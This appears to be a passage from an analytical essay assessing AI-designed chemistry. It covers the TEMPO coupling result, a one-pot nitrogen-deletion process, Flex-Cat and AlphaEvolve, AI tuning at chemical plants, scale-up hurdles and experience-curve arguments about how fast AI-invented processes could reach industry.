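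Some of the gain may be luck, because the highest measured yield among 52 sets of conditions usually slightly overstates the true yield. But luck is unlikely to explain all of it, since yield generally rose with the amount of TEMPO and the first round had already shown a similar benefit.

Chemists also ran 14 couplings by hand in larger vessels. They picked the first four pairs from those that had done well with TEMPO in the robotic screen. Yields rose for three of them, from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%, and fell for the fourth from 49% to 42%. The next ten pairs were a fairer test, because nine of the ten boronic acids had not been in the screen. Yields rose for eight of those pairs and fell for two, in one case by about three-quarters. In all, yields rose for 11 of the 14 pairs and more than doubled for eight.

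For a drug researcher who needs a few milligrams of a new molecule, going from 10% to 33% can determine whether the molecule gets tested, but a manufacturer needs much more than that. OpenAI states that the work doesn't establish that the method will work under manufacturing conditions. Rzymkowski and colleagues are more hopeful about industrial use because the plastics industry already uses 4-hydroxy-TEMPO on a large scale and water washes it out of the product.

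The amount of TEMPO needed is a problem, however. A mole of TEMPO weighs 156 grams. With two moles for each mole of sulfonamide and a 25% yield, making a kilogram of a typical product (250 grams per mole) would take about five kilograms of TEMPO. The best bench result used half as much TEMPO and had a 99% yield, so at that rate a kilogram of product would take about 0.6 kilograms. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, told R&D World that yields measured in such tiny volumes tend to be lower than at larger scale, so five kilograms is probably too high.

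The laboratory also tested the other three proposals. OpenAI reports that experiments confirmed two and disproved one, though it was still analysing the results in June. Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the chemists had picked those four from the top of a very long list, so the result doesn't show how often the model's ideas succeed in general.

### Taking out a nitrogen atom

The project with Google DeepMind began on 2 October 2026 and used a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, together with Maria. The researchers gave it a loose brief, as a supervisor might give a student. They asked it to look for valuable new reagents that would make a new reaction possible, and to design a "one-pot" process, in which every step happens in the same vessel. This saves the cost of separating and purifying the product between steps.

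Within three days the system had produced a detailed plan based on removing a single nitrogen atom from the middle of a molecule. Chemists have many reliable ways of joining two pieces through a nitrogen atom. If they can then remove the nitrogen, the carbon atoms on either side of it bond directly to each other. Gemini proposed using this to connect two common building blocks by a carbon–carbon bond, which appears in many drugs and is often harder to make than a bond to nitrogen.

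Chemists already knew how to delete nitrogen from a molecule. Chemistry World describes a reagent, developed by Mark Levin's group at the University of Chicago, that does this to a wide range of secondary amines (molecules in which a nitrogen links two carbon groups). The nitrogen leaves as gas, and the two carbon fragments react with each other before they can drift apart. At least one fragment must be fairly stable on its own, or other reactions take over. Gemini contributed a one-pot process built around nitrogen deletion and the idea that chemists would want one.

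On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and Maria's models finished analysing the data six days after that. Some promising intermediate substances had formed, but the nitrogen remained. Chemists examined the products and traced the failure to two incompatible ingredients used in nearly all the experiments.

One experiment without that combination had worked, and it supplied the clue to fixing the others. Filling all 384 vessels wasted hundreds of reactions, and testing eight first would have revealed the problem with a fraction of the material. But eight chosen at random would have had only a 2% chance of including the one that worked.

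The chemists did some checks by hand, then had Gemini and Maria plan a new round with the troublesome ingredient replaced and other conditions changed. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In a final round, the laboratory ran seven complete one-pot reactions, and six gave the intended product. By 1 November the team had concluded that the process works with many starting compounds.

Six successes in seven attempts is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the seven pairs were randomly selected from all the pairs someone might want to join, the true rate could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The researchers also found that the AI had misread some of the papers it cited. They thought more computing power would fix some of the system's faults, but that the agents themselves could still be improved a good deal.

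The model took about three of the 31 days to produce its initial idea and plan. The other four weeks went on preparing and running experiments, analysing the results and finding out what had gone wrong. A better reasoner could have saved more than those three days by noticing that the two ingredients would react with each other, which would have made most of the first round unnecessary.

| | TEMPO (OpenAI) | One-pot process (Google DeepMind) |
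|---|---|---|
| Limits that people set | Strategies and reaction types to consider; later, to keep the sulfonamides | A new reaction with a valuable reagent, in one vessel |
| What the model worked out | Sulfonamides as the target; oxidants as the thing to vary; TEMPO as one candidate | Nitrogen deletion as a way to join two building blocks; the experimental plan |
| What experiments supplied | Which oxidant worked, and how much to use | Failure of the first recipe; one exception that worked |
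| What people did later | Chose the proposal; corrected the plan; repeated reactions by hand | Adjusted the plan; found the cause of the failure; ran checks by hand |

Either laboratory would have reported a failure if it had tried only the model's preferred recipe. But in both projects, the model's plan was close enough to a working one that the laboratory could find it with a few hundred or a few thousand quick experiments.

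### Flex-Cat's sixteen ligands

Some systems improve a process with much less reasoning. Researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill built Flex-Cat, a self-driving laboratory in which software uses the results so far to choose the next experiment for robotic equipment. It works on hydroformylation, a reaction that adds carbon monoxide and hydrogen to a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond to produce an aldehyde. Industry uses this reaction to make ingredients for plastics, solvents and detergents. The new carbon can attach at the end of the chain, which gives a linear aldehyde, or further in, which gives a branched one.

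The catalyst is rhodium with a phosphorus compound, called a ligand, attached to it. The ligand, temperature, pressure and concentrations all affect how fast the reaction goes and which aldehyde it favours, so a ligand that looks poor under one set of conditions may be excellent under another. According to Technology Networks' *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments on 16 ligands in three searches, one for the branched product, one for the linear product, and one for catalysts that could switch between the two when the operator changed the conditions.

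The searches found combinations of catalyst and conditions that raised activity more than 2.5-fold, and ligands that did switch. A plant with such a catalyst could perhaps adjust to demand by changing its settings, without replacing its catalyst. The researchers also learned which features make a ligand flexible, which may help chemists design new ones.

Flex-Cat averaged about 42 experiments per ligand. Testing each ligand at every combination of just five temperatures, five pressures and five concentrations would have taken 2,000 experiments, and Flex-Cat completed three different searches with about a third of that number. It saved experiments by learning which settings work, after people had already chosen the metal, the reaction and the 16 ligands. The reported gains are in activity and selectivity. For an expensive metal like rhodium, a plant operator would also want to know how long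 the catalyst lasts and how much of it escapes with the product.

Of the three projects, the one-pot process comes closest to a new method, though it builds on a known reaction. TEMPO and Flex-Cat's catalysts improve reactions chemists already ran. None of the three was derived from physical law alone, and none has yet replaced a process in a factory.

### Who checked the results

Rzymkowski and colleagues point out that Patrick Lam, one of the two chemists Chan–Lam coupling is named after, tested TEMPO in his early work on the reaction. It only occasionally did better than oxygen, but he had tried just a few examples of each kind of ingredient, and air became the usual choice. The team found only two later studies that deliberately used TEMPO or a close relative in such couplings. The findings they present as new are that TEMPO improves the coupling of primary sulfonamides and that it seems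 to do so partly by protecting the boronic acid.

Byrski told R&D World that Molecule.one had searched SciFinder, a standard database of the chemical literature, and that four outside chemists agreed the finding was new enough to publish. The preprint thanks four chemists for their comments, including Lam and Abigail Doyle, a member of the team behind the 3,904 earlier reactions. They were well placed to judge whether the reaction was new, but reading a manuscript can't show whether it works in another laboratory.

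*Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the molecules resulting from the one-pot process don't appear in Enamine REAL or Freedom Space 5.0, two large catalogues of compounds that suppliers expect to be able to make to order. This suggests that the process provides molecules that are otherwise hard to buy, but a molecule can also be missing from a catalogue for other reasons, such as a lack of demand.

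The companies that reported these results also profit from them. Everyone who wrote the TEMPO preprint works for OpenAI or Molecule.one. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* advertises licences for Maria to drug companies, contract manufacturers and AI developers. Byrski said in XYZ's *The race to build the AI scientist* that the company's 2024 plan scheduled its AI's first scientific discovery for the first quarter of 2026, and that the company missed that date by only a month. That schedule gave the company a reason to call a good result a discovery. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* lists an October post explaining why Maria predicts reactions up to three times more accurately than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the company also competes with its former partner.

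None of this makes the numbers wrong, and both teams volunteered their failures. OpenAI reported that experiments had disproved one of the four proposals, and it published a summary showing the model's uncertainty about TEMPO. The Google project's preprint states that nobody foresaw that the ingredients would be incompatible.

In June OpenAI said that independent replication would be a stronger test and had yet to be done. The bench procedures are public and the ingredients are mostly ordinary, so any well-equipped laboratory could attempt a few couplings in a week. The screening results are harder to check because Molecule.one had no plan to release the raw data. The robots estimated yields from how strongly each product absorbs light, using a correction based on density functional theory. An error in that correction would affect a product's estimated yield equally with and without TEMPO,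 so the improvement is more reliable than the yields.

### Comparing the model with random choice

As with the predicted catalysts, we can't tell from the TEMPO result how much the model's reasoning helped unless we know how often a randomly chosen additive would have done as well. If one in ten would have, a random list of ten additives would have a 65% chance of including at least one, and the model's success would be unremarkable.

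Rzymkowski and colleagues compare TEMPO with nine other oxidants and with air alone, but not with a list of oxidants drawn at random or written by chemists. The published accounts of the Google project don't report such a comparison either. The closest comparison with chemists' own work is the earlier screen of 3,904 reactions, which found workable conditions but not TEMPO. That screen didn't compare these oxidants, so it doesn't show that chemists would have missed TEMPO if they had looked.

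A proper test would keep the laboratory the same and change only where the ideas come from, which researchers call an ablation. It could take twenty difficult reactions and prepare four lists of ten additives for each:

- the model's proposals, made after reading the literature;
- additives drawn at random from affordable compounds that dissolve in the solvent;
- the additives that chemists most often use for similar reactions;
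- the choices of chemists who have the same papers and the same amount of time.

The robots would test every list on the same 96 pairs of ingredients, using coded labels so that whoever analyses the results can't tell which list an additive came from. The researchers would decide beforehand what counts as success, such as a rise of at least ten percentage points in the share of reactions with a yield above 30%. They would then repeat each apparent success on new ingredients. People could check the plans for safety but not pick their favourites from the model's list, unless they did the same for the other three lists.

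That comes to 76,800 reactions, plus about 2,000 without any additive. In 2025 Molecule.one reported that it was running 12,000 reactions a week. At that rate, the test would take its laboratory less than seven weeks, not counting the time to buy the ingredients and set up each reaction.

If the random lists succeeded for two of the twenty reactions and the model's lists for ten, the model would clearly be doing better than chance. But if the list of common additives also succeeded for nine or ten, most of the benefit would come from knowing what chemists usually try, and a reference book might do nearly as well. TEMPO could plausibly have been on such a list, since chemists often use it with copper. The chemists on the project found the suggestion surprising, but only a comparison like this could show whether other chemists would have made it.

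The test should also include a second round, in which each participant can respond to the first results. A model might be no better than a chemist at choosing the first ten additives but much better at learning from a thousand measurements, or the reverse. Comparing the two rounds would distinguish these abilities, which the existing projects measure together.

Random choice does much worse when several things have to be right at once. At 12,000 reactions a week, trying a million combinations on a single pair of building blocks would take more than a year and a half. Robots searching at random for any unexpected reaction have found a few, but they can't be relied on to find a particular one. The one-pot process is therefore better evidence for the value of reasoning than TEMPO is. A fair comparison would be with a group of chemists given the same brief, the same three days and the same robots,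 who would also have known about Levin's reagent.

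## What has reached factories and plants

Google runs software and makes chips that AI systems helped design, and a few chemical plants take their settings from AI models. No published case seems to show a factory making a product by a process that an AI system invented.

Some of these improvements tune an existing process by running it at better settings. Others redesign only one part, such as a circuit or a scheduling rule. A new process would make the product by a different route, as Haber–Bosch did for ammonia.

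### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented successes come from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores each version (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Language models rewrite the marked parts, the scoring program tests the results, and the next round starts from the best versions. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the system as most useful where progress can be "clearly and systematically measured".

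According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign tasks to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. It also sped up one routine used in training the Gemini models by 23%. This cut total training time by only 1%, because the routine accounted for about a twentieth of it.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system later proposed a circuit for Google's next AI chip, the TPU, and that engineers built it into the silicon. Google's chief scientist calls the design counterintuitive. Software can check whether two circuits give the same outputs, so engineers can safely accept a design they would never have thought of. AlphaEvolve also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In two days, it found rules for managing a computer's fast memory, a task that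 had previously taken people months.

An earlier system, AlphaChip, decides where to place a chip's components. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that three generations of TPU used AlphaChip's layouts, and that it produces a layout in hours rather than the weeks or months people need.

All these figures come from Google, which now sells AlphaEvolve to other companies. But Google also runs the programs itself at enormous scale, so it would soon notice if they wasted computing power.

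A company can try many more candidates when scoring each one takes little time and computing power. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to test nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its training systems.

Other customers' results are further from production. Substrate, a semiconductor company, runs its simulations of chip-making several times faster. This may help it find a better manufacturing method, but the speedup is not itself a better method. The chipmaker Infineon describes its own work as initial experiments. AlphaEvolve also improved a trained model for power-grid problems, raising the share for which the model could find a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. That result comes from testing the model and does not show a saving on a running grid.

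### Better settings for existing plants

Evonik's system for separating 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, is one of the clearest examples of AI in a working chemical plant. The feed contains several molecules so similar that separating them takes a lot of steam, and its composition keeps changing. Operators traditionally use more energy than necessary so that the product meets its specification despite these changes.

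Evonik engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions, using physical laws and measured properties of the ingredients, and checked the simulation against the real plant. They then trained AI models to reproduce its results in seconds instead of hours. Operators see the recommended settings on a screen and decide whether to use them. Chemical Processing reports that daily steam use has been 6% lower on average since operators got the screen in late 2024. Evonik also reports a fall of more than 8.8% in carbon dioxide emissions and hopes for eventual savings of 9 to 18%. The steam figure compares the plant before and after the change, so other changes in the same period may have contributed.

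Aramco has given AI more control at its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant washes acid gases out of natural gas with a liquid called an amine, then uses steam to clean the amine for reuse. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* describes how engineers trained the AI agents on a simulated plant, checked their reliability, and connected them to a control system that kept the plant's existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, though the companies are still evaluating these figures.

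| Where | What AI changed | Reported gain | Kind of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evonik, 1-butene | Settings of a distillation column | 6% less steam | Tuning |
| Aramco, Fadhili | Control of gas cleaning | 10–15% less amine and steam | Tuning |
| Google data centres | Rule for assigning tasks | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Redesigned part |
| Google's Spanner database | Rule for reorganising stored data | 20% less extra writing | Redesigned part |
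| Google's TPU chips | Layouts and a circuit | Layouts in hours instead of weeks | Redesigned part |
| No published case | A new route to a product | — | New process |

Even large chemical companies have used AlphaEvolve mainly outside chemistry. BASF used it to model its supply network after several attempts with conventional models failed. *Artificial Intelligence Develops High-Performance Alloys from Scrap Metal* describes alloys that benefit from the impurities in scrap, but no foundry seems to have adopted them yet.

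Any exception to the table's empty last row would most likely involve enzymes. Drug makers already use software to help choose changes to an enzyme, and a changed enzyme can sometimes replace a chemical step.

### Why a laboratory result takes years to become a plant

Piotr Byrski of Molecule.one considers the TEMPO reaction a strong starting point for process development, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Process development mostly deals with problems that don't arise in volumes as small as half a drop.

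Heat is usually the first problem in scaling up a reactor. A round tube d metres wide has 4/d square metres of wall for each cubic metre inside, so a tube 1 centimetre wide has 400 square metres and a vessel 2 metres wide has only 2. If the wall passes heat equally well in both, the vessel needs a temperature difference 200 times as large to remove the same heat per cubic metre, such as 200°C instead of 1°C. The reaction also speeds up as it warms. With an energy barrier of 100 kJ/mol, going from 250°C to 260°C makes it about 54% faster, so it gives off about 54% more heat when the plant is already failing to remove enough. Engineers therefore often build a large reactor from thousands of narrow tubes surrounded by coolant.

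Mixing also gets harder in larger vessels. In a turbulent liquid, the power a stirrer needs is proportional to N³D⁵, where N is its rotation speed and D is its width. To mix a vessel ten times as wide in the same time, the stirrer has to turn at the same speed, which takes 100,000 times the power for 1,000 times the liquid. No plant will pay for 100 times as much power per litre, so the large vessel mixes more slowly. If the ingredients react faster than they mix, some regions contain too much of one ingredient and produce by-products that the chemist never saw in the small vessel.

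A laboratory can use a solid catalyst as a fine powder, but several metres of powder would block the gas in a plant, so plants use pellets. Gas reaches the middle of each pellet slowly, so some of the catalyst is barely used. Chemical Processing's *BASF Starts Up 3D-Printed Catalyst Production Plant in Germany* describes catalyst shapes that let gas through more easily and expose more active surface. A manufacturer put them into a sulphuric acid unit in 2025. BASF doesn't attribute the shapes to AI, but they show that reshaping a familiar catalyst can improve a plant without new chemistry.

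Next, somebody has to find out how long the catalyst lasts. One that loses 1% of its activity a month has 70% left after three years, while one that loses 3% a month has only 33%. In a 1,000-hour test, the losses would be about 1.4% and 4.1%, and an ordinary temperature fluctuation could hide the difference.

Recycling also concentrates impurities. Suppose a reaction makes a trace of by-product that stays with the unreacted gas, and the plant returns 98% of that gas on each pass. The by-product builds up until the 2% of gas that leaves carries away as much as the reaction makes. At that point, the loop holds 50 times the amount made in one pass. A laboratory test that sends the gas through only once would not show this buildup.

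The company must then show that the plant is safe if a pump stops or a valve sticks, and obtain permits. A maker of drug ingredients may also need a medicines regulator to approve the change. Companies test even advisory software before adopting it. Evonik and Imubit (2026) announced a pilot in Singapore that uses AI models to estimate how much life a catalyst has left and to explore "what-if" questions. The models only provide advice to staff, and Evonik will decide on any further use after reviewing the results under its safety rules.

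The last obstacle is that owners have already paid for their old plants. BASF's new plant in Louisiana, which makes a single ingredient of polyurethane foam, cost $1 billion (*BASF inaugurates new $1 billion MDI production facility*). Suppose an existing plant has running costs of $300 per tonne of a chemical, and a new process would cut that to $240 but needs a $1 billion plant to make a million tonnes a year. If investors want a 10% annual return, the new plant has to earn another $100 a tonne, which brings its cost to $340. The owner will sensibly keep the old plant running, although the new process is 20% cheaper to operate. A better catalyst that fits into the old reactor doesn't require a new plant, so it is likely to reach industry sooner than a new process.

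### Twenty years or five

Developing a commercial catalyst takes 15 to 20 years, according to the US Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory. AZoM reports that Argonne has received $2.77 million from the department's research agency, ARPA-E, to help cut that to less than five years. The project will collect measurements, calculations and published results in a shared library, use AI to choose tests for robotic laboratories, and try the best catalysts at pilot scale. It is one of 12 projects in a $34 million programme called CATALCHEM-E.

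The pilot tests matter as much as the AI. Even if a laboratory found the right catalyst on the first day, the programme would miss its target unless the remaining work took less than five years. That may be possible, since BASF opened its first ammonia plant four years after Haber's demonstration. But BASF had no older ammonia-synthesis plants to compete with, and the programme has about a thirtieth of the money spent on the Louisiana plant.

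W. R. Grace, an American chemical manufacturer, made an agreement with Molecule.one in a more direct attempt to get chemistry found by AI into production. Grace's parent company, Standard Industries, had offered $1 million for the best AI system for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a molecule to a series of reactions that could make it. More than 30 teams entered, and Molecule.one won.

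Systems that plan chemical syntheses often propose reactions that can't happen. Molecule.one's *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* (2025) describes how the company's chemists rated more than 4,500 proposed reactions, from "nonsense" to "safe bet", and how the company used three models to filter out the bad ones. In a test on 32 molecules, the chemists found no impossible reactions in the system's routes. In the final of the competition, the system at first found no routes to the judges' molecules on its normal settings, and the team had to adjust it quickly.

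W. R. Grace's *Grace and Molecule.one to Transform Peptide Building Block Synthesis* (8 December 2025) announced a multi-year agreement between the two companies. The first phase focuses on finding better ways to make building blocks for peptides, the class of molecules that includes the new weight-loss drugs. Byrski called the agreement the first use of an AI discovery platform designed to support chemical manufacturing through to full production.

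A year later, neither company seems to have announced a route in production. Molecule.one's news for 2026 includes its discoveries with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but nothing further about Grace. That may mean little, because manufacturers often keep their routes secret and a year is short even for an easy change. Their work is still one of the more promising places to look for a first example, because companies usually make such ingredients in modest amounts in general-purpose equipment, so a new route might not need a new plant.

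### Experience curves

A process usually keeps getting cheaper after industry adopts it. An experience curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time total output to date doubles. If the fall is 20%, a product that costs $1,000 a tonne after the first 1,000 tonnes will cost $800 after 2,000 and $640 after 4,000.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought research note, collects estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve costs in different industries. The last column converts these estimates into percentages.

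| Sector | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |

The figures for chips and the whole economy are based on doublings of research spending instead of units made, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. The curves also don't prove that experience causes all of the fall. Larger plants are often cheaper per tonne, and lower prices themselves increase sales and therefore production.

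Experience curves favour whichever process came first. If a new process starts at $1,000 a tonne and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative output, that output must grow more than eightfold before the process undercuts a rival that costs $500 a tonne. Someone has to pay for the expensive tonnes made before that point. The old process is already cheap, though it now improves slowly because its next doubling may take decades.

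Davidson and Hadshar use these curves to estimate how fast robots could build more robots once AI can do all the thinking. They guess that the number of robots would first double in about a year, and that it would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. If that took three doublings, each doubling would take 79% as long as the one before. The doubling times, 1 + 0.79 + 0.63 + 0.5 and so on, add up to no more than 4.9 years, so growth would run into some physical limit within five years. If the slowest chemical industries set the pace, the growth rate would take ten doublings to double, and the total would be about 15 years. They call the work rough and accept that one kind of equipment that improves slowly could hold back everything else.

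### Would better thinking steepen the curve?

The estimate uses learning curves from human industry, and critics object that a superintelligence should learn faster than people. Both sides accept some gain but disagree about its form.

The machine might learn, say, ten times as much as people do from each unit it makes. It would then be as far along the curve after 1,000 tonnes as people are after 10,000. Ten times the output is about 3.3 doublings, so at a 20% reduction per doubling, its costs would be 52% lower than people's at the same output. The gap would stay at 52% however much it made, because after the initial jump both costs would fall by 20% with each doubling.

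The other possibility is a steeper curve. If the machine's costs fell by 30% per doubling instead of 20%, ten doublings would take them from $1,000 to $28 instead of $107, and its lead would keep growing. Defenders of the original estimate find this hard to believe because the machine's advantage in learning from each unit would have to keep growing too. To match the machine's cost after ten doublings, people would have to make about 60 times as many units as it had. After twenty, they would have to make about 4,000 times as many.

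The critics' best answer is that people sometimes stop learning. A group of ten-year-olds building robots might never get below a certain cost, however many they built, rather than just needing ten times as many attempts as professional engineers. Modern engineers can also skip attempts. By measuring the rope and calculating the load, they can build a rope bridge that holds on the first try, where earlier builders may have needed many failures.

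The bridge example is a good argument for skipping steps, but it depends on knowing how strong the rope is. A machine might save several expensive doublings on a new arrangement of familiar equipment, but probably fewer on a new catalyst.

Defenders of the original estimate concede that a machine might discover a better way of doing research, as people once discovered the scientific method, and learn 10,000 times as much from each unit. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, that would reduce them by about 95%. It would hardly matter to a manufacturer whether this was one large jump or a steeper curve.

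AlphaEvolve's results show a machine running cheap trials much faster than people could. They don't settle the dispute, which is about how much a machine learns from each expensive trial. Better evidence would come from comparing how many pilot runs a machine and a human team need to bring the same process to the same performance.

### How much the absence proves

No plant runs on a process invented by AI. The TEMPO results date from June 2026 and the one-pot process from November. If a new catalyst takes 15 to 20 years to commercialise, there would almost certainly be no such plant yet, whether or not machines are good at inventing processes.

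Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that current AI systems can invent useful industrial processes. If they can, the chance that a plant would already be using a process they invented might be 2%, and if they can't, it is zero. Finding no such plant should lower that person's estimate from 50% to about 49.5%.

The absence of known changes in large plants is somewhat more informative about older methods. Molecule.one has sold deep-learning software for planning chemical routes since 2019, and researchers found the nickel–gallium methanol catalyst by calculation in 2014. Neither has led to a publicly known change in a large plant. But twelve years is less than the usual development time, and AI systems in 2019 were far weaker than today's.

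The absence of commercial examples will become more informative as the methods that industry can adopt fastest have time to reach it. New ways to make drug ingredients and catalysts that fit existing reactors should appear first, perhaps within a few years. If the Department of Energy's projects have put no catalyst into commercial use by the early 2030s, that would be real evidence that AI hasn't removed the main delays. It would not show whether AI had failed to produce good ideas or companies had too little reason to build them.
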